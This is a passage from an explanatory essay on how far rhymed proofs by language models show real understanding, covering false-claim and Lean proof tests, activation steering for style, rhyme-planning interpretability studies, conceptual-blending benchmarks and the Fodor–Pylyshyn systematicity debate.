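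Form is easier to check than content. A program with a pronouncing dictionary can test the rhymes and count the lines, and readers who haven't seen the scores for the mathematics can judge the quality of the poem. The ideal method for checking the content is one that style cannot influence.

One way to test whether content stays correct under a form is to ask for a proof of something false. MathArena does this with claims that recent research papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to check whether the model claims to have one. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. Researchers could give a model the same false claims twice, asking for ordinary prose once and couplets once. If the model claimed proofs more often in verse, the form would be damaging its judgment, and the judge's taste in poetry would not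 affect the count. This test would not catch skipped steps in proofs of true theorems.

For mathematical content, the strongest test of correctness is a computer-checked proof in Lean. MathArena's Lean test uses a checker that also stops a model from quietly changing the theorem. Its September 2026 edition had 53 theorems from recent research. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 36%. Writing proofs in Lean is hard in itself, so a model that fails may still have a sound argument in words.

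Lean cannot read a poem, and a person or model translating the poem into Lean may supply the missing reason without noticing, as a friendly reader does. It is better to have the model write both the poem and a Lean proof with the same steps. The computer checks the Lean proof, and a person looks for the line of verse that gives each step and its reason. The theorem should be less famous than Euclid's, because Lean's mathematics library already contains a proof that there are infinitely many primes, which a model could copy. For GPT-4's poem, this comparison would find a line for every step but no line for the remainder of 1.

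## Whether form and content are separate inside the model

If a model can turn any finished text into verse, the rhymes in a rhymed proof are no extra evidence of how well it handles the argument. If the verse and the content shape each other as the model writes, the two are harder to separate. Researchers can partly tell which is happening by recording the numbers a model computes as it writes and changing them to see the effect. OpenAI kept GPT-4's internals private, so the evidence comes from other models.

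### Finding a direction and steering along it

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. In the open model Qwen3-32B, the list has 5,120 numbers. One can treat it as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, and many properties of text seem to correspond to directions in that space.

To find a direction for poetic style, researchers run the model on many questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to be poetic, and average the activations for each condition. If the activations were a list of only three numbers, the averages might be (2, 1, 5) for ordinary answers and (2, 4, 4) for poetic ones. The poetic direction is the difference, (0, 3, −1). To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model answers a new question with no instruction about style. If the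 answer comes out poetic, the direction helps to cause the style.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, found such directions for styles including happy, concise, French, poetic and rap, using 10,000 harmless instructions. They then built each direction into the model permanently by editing its weights. Whatever a layer adds to the activations has some component along the style direction, and the edit makes that component a little more than twice as large. In symbols, an output matrix W becomes

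W + α r rᵀ W

where r is the direction scaled to length 1 and α is the strength, which worked best between 1.1 and 1.4. To mix two styles, Xu and Sheng added their directions together.

They compared the edits with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked for the style. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was in the right style and scored its quality out of 10. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 7.89 for quality.

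| Style | Method | Answers in the style | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of eight styles | System prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| Average of eight styles | Edit | 95% | 7.13 |
| Poetic | System prompt | 97% | 7.58 |
| Poetic | Edit | 92% | 7.17 |
| Mixed | System prompt | 75% | 7.55 |
| Pessimistic and poetic | Edit | 95% | 7.36 |
| Emoji and poetic | Edit | 92% | 7.12 |

These results support the view that style is a layer over content. Averaging over thousands of unrelated instructions removes anything specific to one subject, yet what remains is enough to make answers to new questions poetic. Styles can also be added together, as we would expect if they were separate layers. The edited Llama model lost less than one percentage point on six of seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

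The tests are a fairly easy check, though, because they are mostly multiple choice, and a model can pick the right option without writing any verse. The style judge was also lenient. It was told to reject only answers that clearly lacked the style, so an answer could pass as poetic without a single rhyme. The edits also sometimes changed the content. When Xu and Sheng gave a pessimistic direction to a model that describes pictures, it kept the stop sign and the passing car from its original description, dropped the pedestrians and shops, and added stone lions and lanterns.

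The edits also could not supply anything the model lacked, which makes sense because they only amplify what the layers already output. When Xu and Sheng tried to create a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids, the answers were inconsistent and showed less expertise than those produced by prompting.

### Languages as a form

Work on translation offers stronger evidence for separation, if the choice of language counts as a kind of form. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made of 30 million units called features. Each feature tends to be active for something recognizable, such as smallness or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features led to an answer in the stand-in, then checked the result by turning the same features up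 or down in Claude itself.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and a separate group tracked the language. They could change each part independently. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the language features made it give the same answer in a different language. So at least for one-word answers, the model seems to work out the content first and then put it into the required form.

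### When style damages truth

Xu and Sheng's edits did worst on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, where both models they tested lost more than three points. In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found much larger problems when they steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat toward the style of Shakespeare or of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. When asked which birds can add up numbers as well as humans, a model steered toward Shakespeare replied in garbled language that feathered fowls can.

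They attribute this to style and truth overlapping inside the model. They looked at attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, they found a style direction by comparing ordinary answers with stylized ones, and a truth direction by comparing true answers with false ones. In different heads, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so moving along one hardly affected the other. But the directions overlapped more in some heads that responded strongly to both style and truth.

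Suppose that in one of these heads the style direction is (1, 0) and the truth direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Each step toward the style is then also 0.6 of a step away from truth. Shen and colleagues' method, StyliTruth, removes the part of the truth direction that lies along the style direction, leaving (0, 0.8). It can then push along both the style direction and the remaining truth direction without either push undoing the other. (The real method uses several directions for each property and adjusts the strength for each token.) The push toward the style still moves away from the original truth direction, so StyliTruth compensates for the overlap without removing it.

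With the novel's style, 50% of StyliTruth's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 31% for the most truthful of the earlier methods that produced a strong style. When Shen and colleagues pushed the model toward style and truth without separating the two directions, the score was 32%, so the separation seems to matter. With Shakespeare's style, StyliTruth scored 39% and the best earlier method 33%. All of these figures are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had 72 questions and that the gain for Shakespeare was only four questions.

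The size of the original damage is also unclear, because the comparison has no score for the model without steering. The closest substitute is a method that gave only 8% of its answers the novel's style, and 60% of its answers were truthful and informative. Steering is also cruder than asking for a style, because it pushes the activations whether or not the style suits the sentence, while a model asked for verse can adjust word by word. Still, the overlap means that style is not fully separate from content, even for something as general as tone.

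### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Rhyme is a harder case for the layer picture than tone. A writer can choose gloomier words one at a time, but a rhyme at the end of a line restricts the words before it, because they have to lead to it naturally.

Anthropic's researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write each line of a poem without much forethought and pick a rhyming word at the end. They tested this with a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

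When Lindsey and colleagues traced which features led Claude to write "rabbit", they found important ones at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". They then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The changes worked only at the line break.

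The chosen word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the words "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude dropped the comparison and called the hunger "a powerful habit". Researchers call it forward planning when an earlier internal state makes a particular word or rhyme appear later, as when Claude stored "rabbit" at the line break. They call it backward planning when the same state also shapes the words in between to lead up to that word or rhyme, as when Claude wrote "like a".

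Lindsey and colleagues also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the stand-in model may lack the right features. They also chose their case studies from successes, and say the tracing method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

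### Do other models plan?

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude, whose internals are private, but three groups ran simpler versions on open models in 2026.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and computed a direction from one family to another by subtracting average activations. They added the direction at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. In all 23 models, adding the direction at the last word changed the rhyme of the second line.

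One test for backward planning removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model finish the second line again. For example, the model would see only "And stood for years, enduring every" from a line that originally ended in "trick". If it chose a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance, the line must have been leading there. Every model beat chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one. The steered lines are a good control because the subject of the first line, if it favored any rhyme, favored the old one.

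In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found forward planning for couplets but little backward planning. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When they turned down its features for the first line's sound and turned up those for a different sound, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

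Their backward test compared two second lines, one written normally and one written under steering. They removed the last word of each line and steered the model toward the new rhyme as it finished the line. The model found that rhyme about equally often in both cases, which suggests that the steered line had not been fitted to it. In the process they traced, the model starts the line with little planning. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line make it retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

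The same models did plan over shorter distances. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activated features for "accountant" before it wrote "an". The smallest models always wrote "a".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where the information about the rhyme sits and whether the model uses it there. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to guess the coming rhyme word from the activations at one token. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes could read a good deal about the rhyme at the line break. But information can be present without having any effect, so they also swapped activations between runs. They took the activations at one token from a run whose first line ended in "silent dread" and put them into a run whose line ended in "silent doom". If the second line then rhymed with "dread",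 as in "heard a creaking bed", the model was using the information at that token. These are the percentages of second lines that took the new rhyme:

| Model | Swap at last word | Swap at line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The last word of the first line controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30, and after that the line break did. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. They used only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between this model and the others is too large to be explained by the small sample. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and an older Gemma model.

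### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. The last word of the first line has its own sound, so a model that changes its rhyme when researchers edit that word may only be using its sound once it needs a rhyme. Maar and colleagues call this effect forward planning, while Ma and Rui say only that the model conditions on the rhyme word. The line break has no sound of its own, so an effect there, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, is much better evidence of a plan.

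The two tests for backward planning also measure different things. Maar and colleagues compare a line with chance, so a line passes even if only its last few words lead to the rhyme. For example, "Bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter test, checking whether the steered line helps more than the original one when the model is already steered toward the new rhyme. In a minority of couplets, they did find features that prepared a short phrase such as "in the night". Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in a Gemma model that carry the rhyme forward and mostly affect the words near the end of the line. Both sets of results are consistent with models usually adapting the last few words to a rhyme and rarely the whole line.

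The choice of models matters too. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen-3, a family in which Ma and Rui found no use of the line break at any size. Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan more because it is more capable or because it was trained differently. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to plan, because it always predicts the next word of a human text and never has to finish a line that it began badly. Models that train on their own attempts do have to finish such lines, so more recent models may plan further ahead, but none of the three groups tested this.

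### What planning means for a rhymed proof

When the model does plan ahead, it fits form and wording to each other from early in the line, rather than adding rhyme to finished prose. In the carrot couplet, the form even affected the content, since swapping the planned word turned a comparison with an animal into a remark about a habit. Such a change is harmless in a poem about a carrot, but in a proof the next step is fixed, so the model has to find a rhyme that lets it state that step.

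A model that leaves the rhyme until late in the line can state the step and then add a short phrase that rhymes. GPT-4's "And add one, just to be clever" fits this pattern. No one can check whether GPT-4 wrote the line that way, but the padding in its poem is what one would expect from short-range planning like that in the Qwen-3 models.

Planning doesn't show that a model understands the argument in its verse. To plan a rhyme, the model needs to know which words rhyme, which of them suit the topic, and which phrases lead up to them. Maar and colleagues point out that earlier poetry programs did well with fairly simple tools. Claude's planning could also produce nonsense. After a first line about "a bot named Claude", the model fitted in the inserted word "green" by writing "who tried to be helpful and green".

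None of these studies used a poem that contains an argument, but the methods would work on one. Researchers could look for the internal state that stands for "add one" in a rhymed version of Euclid's proof and replace it with one for "add two", as Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California. The proof would then fail, because the product of all the listed primes is even, so adding two gives another number divisible by 2. A model that was using the argument should stop claiming that no listed prime divides the new number. If it still wrote the usual conclusion in couplets, it would be producing the verse without using the mathematics.

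## Whether distant ideas are merged or set side by side

A poem can state a proof correctly, with every rhyme planned in advance, and still keep the mathematics and the poetry apart. Whether this counts as combining ideas depends on the definition. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave a broad one in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), where she described one of the three main kinds of creativity as "making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas". Her examples include poetic imagery, collage, and a physicist's comparison of an atom to the solar system.

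A rhyming proof could meet Boden's definition, and so could a collage of unrelated pieces. The definition does not separate these from the physicist's comparison of an atom to the solar system, which does more because it uses a fact about the solar system (small bodies circle a heavy center) to suggest something about the atom.

### What makes a blend

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier and the cognitive scientist Mark Turner developed a theory of how people merge ideas. As Fauconnier and Turner (2003) describe it, a person finds a partial match between two ideas, carries selected parts of each into a new "blended" idea, and then works out consequences that neither idea had alone, which they call emergent structure.

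*Metaphor, Metonymy, and Binding* analyzes a joke from Washington in February 1998, when the film *Titanic* was popular and President Clinton seemed to be surviving a scandal: "If Clinton were the Titanic, the iceberg would sink." Clinton matches the ship and the scandal matches the iceberg. The two stories share an abstract pattern in which something powerful runs into a threat that ought to destroy it. The collision comes from the story of the ship, and the survival comes from politics. The sinking iceberg comes from neither story, because ships don't sink icebergs and the scandal involved no literal sinking.

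Turner and Fauconnier (1998), in *Conceptual Integration Networks*, treat blending of this kind as a general mental operation, like analogy, so it need not be rare or brilliant.

Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, whose models produced the "market colony", turned the theory into rules that a judge can apply. Their prompt uses a cyborg as its example. An organism regulates itself by keeping things like its temperature steady, and a machine regulates itself through feedback, so both inputs shape the same property of the cyborg. The cyborg's ability to replace its parts without waiting for tissue to heal is emergent, because neither an organism nor a machine has it. Its ability to be rebooted is not, because machines already have it. They also warn against using one input as an adjective for the other, as in "a radioactive solar system".

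Like the radioactive solar system, a rhyming proof usually sets two ideas side by side. The rhyme affects only how the proof sounds. Rewriting GPT-4's poem about primes as prose removes the rhymes and some padding but leaves the argument unchanged. Lem's electronic bard came closer to merging its ideas in places. For example, "converge" applies to both lips and mathematical sequences.

A poem could blend Euclid's proof with its rhyme scheme. Suppose the first stanza lists four sounds as the poem's line endings, and only the last line ends in a fifth. The reader would hear that the list was incomplete, just as the proof shows that any finite list of primes is. The rhyme scheme and the proof would then share an abstraction, a supposedly complete list that is missing something. The prompt asked for every line to rhyme, so GPT-4 could hardly have written this poem.

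*Evaluating Creative Generative AI with Conceptual Blending* (Xi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Turner co-wrote, defines creativity as joining distinct domains to produce something that neither could supply alone. It excludes stylistic prompting, which in the paper's view only raises "surface novelty". By that standard, the usual rhyming proof is not creative, though it may still be hard to write. A model that doesn't blend ideas in such a proof has not failed, because nobody asked it to. But a good rhyming proof is no evidence that the model can merge two ideas, which has to be tested with a task that requires merging them.

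### Random pairs

KOMBINE, a benchmark by Schapiro and colleagues, has three such tasks. It uses 283 well-known entities from Wikidata, a free online database of facts, across 21 domains such as medicine, food and religion. Each question randomly pairs two entities from different domains, for example the blue whale and the mattress.

In the association task, a model links the two ideas through a chain of facts. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", which radio stations played. The song is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*, and the swirls in that painting depict the Milky Way.

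The analogy task asks for two chains of facts with the same relations in the same order. The model must then transfer an idea from one subject to the other to invent something new. Claude Fable 5 noted that a blue whale's skin hosts barnacles, which feed on plankton, and that a mattress's cover hosts dust mites, which feed on skin flakes. A vacuum cleaner removes dust mites from a mattress, so the model invented a "whale groomer drone" that removes barnacles from a whale.

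In the blending task, the model names an abstraction that fits both inputs and describes the blend in four to six properties. It must label each property as coming from the first input, the second, both, or neither.

Schapiro and colleagues tested 35 models, from small open ones to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and 75 people whom they recruited online. An association is valid if every link is true. An analogy is valid if every fact is true and the relations match, and a blend is valid if the abstraction really fits both inputs. An invalid answer gets zero on everything else, including originality. These are the percentages of valid answers:

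| | Factual associations | Valid analogies | Valid blends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 35 models | 59.0 | 53.4 | 43.4 |
| 75 people | 22.1 | 32.9 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 | 70.0 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4 | 86.7 | 56.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Blending was the hardest task on average for both models and people, but the best blenders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on blends than on analogies. The scores suggest that each model got 30 pairs per task, so one pair is worth 3.3 points and small differences between models mean little. Even so, 25 valid blends out of 30 random pairs is much better evidence of merging than any number of rhymed proofs.

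### The missing abstraction

Most of the models' failures came from naming an abstraction that did not fit both inputs. When they found a valid one, they described a coherent blend 97.1% of the time. Schapiro and colleagues call this the abstraction bottleneck.

One example pairs photosynthesis with bread. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed "a porous carbohydrate matrix whose air pockets are made by living gas exchange". This fits bread, because yeast gives off the gas that makes the bubbles, but not a leaf, because the gases passing through its air spaces did not make them. GPT-5.6 Sol made the reverse mistake. Its abstraction had gas spaces controlling how energy is converted, which fits a leaf but not dough, where the conversion produces the gas spaces.

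Of the leading models that Schapiro and colleagues compared on this pair, only Claude Opus 4.6 passed. It proposed an activating agent that causes an "inert substance" to rise into "a structured energy rich product". The agent is presumably yeast in one case and sunlight in the other. The answer is reasonable but not obviously better than the two that failed, since carbon dioxide and water "rise" into sugar only figuratively, whereas dough literally rises. The failed answers also made more specific claims, which gave the judges more to find fault with. Some of the bottleneck may therefore come from the instruction to be specific, which is sensible but leads judges to mark down a near miss more than a vague answer.

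The 97.1% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a blend can be coherent while barely fusing its inputs. The judges scored fusion separately, giving the top mark to blends with both a shared property and an emergent one. On the pairs where its abstraction was valid, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 91% of the available fusion marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found many more valid abstractions, got about 66%.

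Schapiro and colleagues suggest that models may struggle with abstraction because they lack experience of the world. They base this on brain-imaging studies that link creative combination in people to mental imagery. Lynn (2026), in *Conceptual Blending in Humans and Language Models*, also connects human blending to having a body, and asks what mechanism could produce such natural-seeming blends in a model without one. But the 75 people presumably all had experience of everyday things like bread, and blending was their worst task too.

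Schapiro and colleagues' other explanation fits both groups. Blending two things may take more work than making an analogy because it requires a new description that fits both, while an analogy can describe the first using structure the second already has.

### Inventions that repeat

Schapiro and colleagues checked how often two models invented nearly the same thing from the same pair in the analogy and blending tasks. They counted two properties as the same if a program scored their similarity in meaning above a fixed threshold. By this measure, 412 of the 2,070 inventions, about one in five, shared at least two properties with another model's invention.

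To combine opera and documentary film, Claude Fable 5.1 invented a "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash a "docu-opera". Both include archival footage, sung testimony and melodies taken from speech.

Shared training data could explain this. Steve Reich and Beryl Korot's *The Cave* (1993) is a stage work built on filmed interviews, with melodies taken from the speakers' voices, and both models may have been trained on descriptions of it or similar works and reproduced the idea. Alternatively, the question may have few good answers, and anyone who thinks for long about joining opera and documentary film will probably arrive at sung testimony independently.

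Two results help separate these explanations. The first is that 37.3% of blends overlapped in this way, compared with 2.6% of inventions from analogies. The same models with the same training data produced both, so the task must matter a lot. In an analogy, each model picks its own chains of facts, so the models have already diverged before they invent anything, whereas in a blend they all have to look for what the same two things have in common. Part of the gap is probably mechanical. Inventions averaged 3.8 properties and the prompt asked for four to six per blend, so the analogy inventions must have had fewer, which left less to overlap.

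The other result suggests that training contributes to the overlap. Pairs of models from the same company overlapped 9.3% of the time, compared with 4.1% for pairs from different companies. If models overlapped only because there are few good answers, the two rates should be about equal. The same-company effect was strong for DeepSeek and Anthropic but absent for OpenAI, whose models overlapped with each other slightly less than with other companies' models.

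The narrow task probably causes most of the overlap, with shared training adding to it. Schapiro and colleagues do not report how often people's valid blends of opera and documentary film overlap. If people's blends overlapped as often as the models' do, the models' overlap would be little evidence about their training. GPT's poems also have a narrow house style, but a shortage of good answers can't be the reason there, because the models had thousands of other good poems to choose from.

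### How far to trust the scores

Most of these figures depend on judgments by other language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone decided whether facts were true, with instructions to accept anything plausible. A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 judged the blends and inventions.

One of the researchers rated 60 answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the panel had decided. Across the resulting 150 judgments, the researcher agreed with the panel's majority 66% of the time. Agreement was 75% when the panel was unanimous but only about 50% on the 54 judgments where the panel was split, which is roughly chance for a yes-or-no question.

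With that much noise, the ten-point gap between analogies and blends is less certain than it looks. The ranking of models hardly changed when Schapiro and colleagues kept only the unanimous verdicts. That supports the order but not the percentages, because all three judges could be making the same mistakes. The judges don't seem to strongly favor models from their own companies, at least for blends, since Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the most valid ones with no Google model on the panel.

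The comparison with people is weaker still. The participants were ordinary online workers who did fifteen unfamiliar exercises in a strict format, and a skipped item counted as zero. Among blends with a valid abstraction, the judges found only about 60% of the participants' coherent, compared with 97.1% of the models'. That gap could reflect a real difference in ability, or the participants could have been tired by the end of the task. Schapiro and colleagues point out that scientists and artists might do better.

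The measures of surprise and originality have a different weakness because they rely on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An idea counts as surprising if its embedding is far from those of its inputs, and as original if its embedding is far from those of the other models' responses. The model rankings barely change with the choice of embedding program.

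Even a consistent distance score may measure the wrong thing. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) examines simpler tests, which ask a model for a set of words and score how far apart they are. Nobody had established that such tests predict creative achievement in models, and they have only limited predictive value for people. KOMBINE avoids rewarding nonsense for being distant by scoring it zero. The percentages of valid answers don't use embeddings, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

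*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* also compares KOMBINE with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Across models, the correlation between the two is 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match, while a test of scientific idea generation correlates only 0.18 with MMLU-Pro. So a good KOMBINE score partly reflects general ability, which makes it harder to tell how much of a high score comes from skill at combining ideas. This overlap isn't surprising, since a model has to know how leaves work before it can blend them with bread.

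### Peeled apples

*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, gave people and models a simpler task, and people did better. It looked at phrases that combine two concepts. A peeled apple is white, although neither apples nor peeled things in general are. For an apple on a toothpick, being unstable counts as a new property, but being delicious doesn't, because apples already are.

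Most of the phrases were unusual. When a phrase's two words did appear together in a large collection of books, they typically did so about half as often as chance would predict.

A judge rated how strongly the whole phrase and each of its parts had a property. The score is the phrase's rating minus the higher of the two parts' ratings, or zero if the result is negative. If the judge rated whiteness at 90 for "peeled apple", 20 for "apple" and 10 for "peeled", the score would be 70.

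In one task, the models had to name a new property of a given phrase. In the other, they got a noun and a property, and had to add something to the noun so that the property appeared. Given "apple" and "rare", for instance, "a blue apple" is a good answer because blue things aren't usually rare. These are the average scores out of 100:

| | GPT-4o | o1 | Five students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a new property of a phrase | 40.8 | 43.5 | 49.2 |
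| Complete a phrase to give it a new property | 20.4 | 32.6 | 38.0 |

The students' lead is less solid than it looks in the table. Up to three students answered each set of questions, and Song and colleagues reported the best result. When they gave the models a similar advantage by keeping the best of five answers, GPT-4o scored 57.8 and 38.9, well ahead of the students on the first task and barely ahead on the second. But this method inflates the models' scores, because they chose the best answers using the judge's own scores.

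The students also had an easier task than the people in KOMBINE, since they wrote short phrases in their own time and did not have to sort facts into labeled boxes. The models in the students' study were also older. The two studies therefore don't really conflict about people, whose performance seems to depend largely on how the question is put.

In both the peeled-apple study and KOMBINE, the models' typical mistake was to offer something that already belonged to one of the parts. In the peeled-apple study, they named properties that fitted the phrase well but that the noun or its modifier already had. In KOMBINE, Claude Fable 5.1 labeled a description of bread as a description of both bread and photosynthesis.

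## Whether one success implies the related ones

A person who can put Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes into rhyme can almost certainly do the same for another short proof they understand, such as the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. People who read a good rhyming proof by a language model tend to assume that the model could do this too, which is much of the reason the poem seemed important. The assumption holds only if the model is systematic.

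### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The best-known case against neural networks dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism. This is the theory that the mind works as a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. Jerry Fodor was a philosopher and Zenon Pylyshyn a cognitive scientist, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

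1. The ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand others. No native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl but has no idea how to say that the girl loves John.
2. The same holds for thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
4. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts (John, the girl and loving) in different arrangements.
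5. In a connectionist network, a link between two units means only that one affects the other. It never means that one is a part of the other.
6. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except in the sense that a network might be the hardware on which a system of structured symbols runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind punctate if it can have one ability without the related ones, and they compare this to learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A traveler could memorize the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still be unable to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because any entry can be learned without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that even animals don't have punctate minds. They were prepared to bet that people would rarely find an animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can never learn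 to choose the one where the triangle is larger.

The argument applies to grammar, not vocabulary. A person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", and nobody would call that person's mind a set of unrelated abilities. Similarly, a model's failure to put an unfamiliar theorem into rhyme proves nothing. Failure matters when the model can prove the theorem in prose and can write the verse form on other subjects.

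### Smolensky's reply

Some critics replied that people are less systematic than the first two premises claim. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that people are systematic and tried to build the missing parts into a network.

A network can't reliably represent who does what to whom by having one unit for John as agent, another for Mary as object, another for loving, and so on. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally switches on the units for John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as objects, and loving and hating. The thought that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally switches on exactly the same units, so the network can't distinguish the two thoughts.

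Smolensky's method multiplies instead. Let the network represent John by the numbers (1, 2) and Mary by (3, 1), and let it represent the role of lover by (1, 0) and that of loved one by (0, 1). To put John in the role of lover, the network multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives a small grid. It does the same for Mary as the loved one and adds the two grids:

| Thought | First row | Second row |
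| --- | --- | --- |
| John loves Mary | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The first column always holds the lover and the second the loved one. With less tidy role numbers, John and Mary would be mixed throughout the grid, but the network could still recover who loves whom. If a network that represents thoughts this way can represent John loving Mary, it can also represent Mary loving John.

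This did not satisfy Fodor, who subtitled his 1997 paper *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* "Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work". *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma that the original argument poses for any such proposal. If a network can't explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by running a system of structured mental symbols, it is not an alternative to the theory that Fodor and Pylyshyn already held. The second half of the dilemma matters to psychologists who want to know which theory deserves the credit, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a model can rhyme other proofs, since a network that runs a symbol system could do that.

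### Behaving systematically and having to

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that the original debate was about why minds always behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could do so. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, which could be "Ann saw Ann", "Ann saw Bob", "Bob saw Ann" and "Bob saw Bob". A speaker who had memorized all four as a list would behave systematically. But memorization doesn't explain why every speaker knows all four, when a list of three would have been just as easy to learn.

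One successful poem is good evidence that a model can write the related ones if the model's design guarantees that it can recombine whatever it has learned. If the model just happens to be systematic in some areas, researchers have to test the others too.

### SCAN

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the question in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), which introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard tool for machine translation. They tried 180 network designs and trained each five times.

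The best design, trained on a random 80% of the commands, got 99.8% of the rest right. With 4% of the commands for training, accuracy was about 93%. The test commands were very similar to the training ones, so these scores are weaker evidence of generalization than they appear. In the version with 2% for training, every test command without "and" or "after" also appeared in the training data, about eight times on average, so the networks mostly had to join two familiar halves.

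The next test used commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training. The best design got only 20.8% right, and only 60.2% when the experimenters gave it the correct length of each answer. In the last test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but included other verbs in every kind of command. A person who learns a new verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni report that the networks failed "spectacularly" at this kind of generalization.

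*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), by other researchers, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up by Lake, Baroni and a colleague also criticized the first tests and proposed a new one that combined familiar words in unfamiliar ways, such as "jump around right". The networks still did not learn compositionally. Networks of another type did better, but their errors had no consistent pattern.

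The "jump" test also seems a little unfair. The training data gives a network no evidence that "jump" works like "walk", since "jump" appeared in no combinations, unlike every other action word, which appeared in many. People know that a new verb will combine like the old ones because they have learned thousands of verbs, and the networks had no such experience.

### Practice at learning new words

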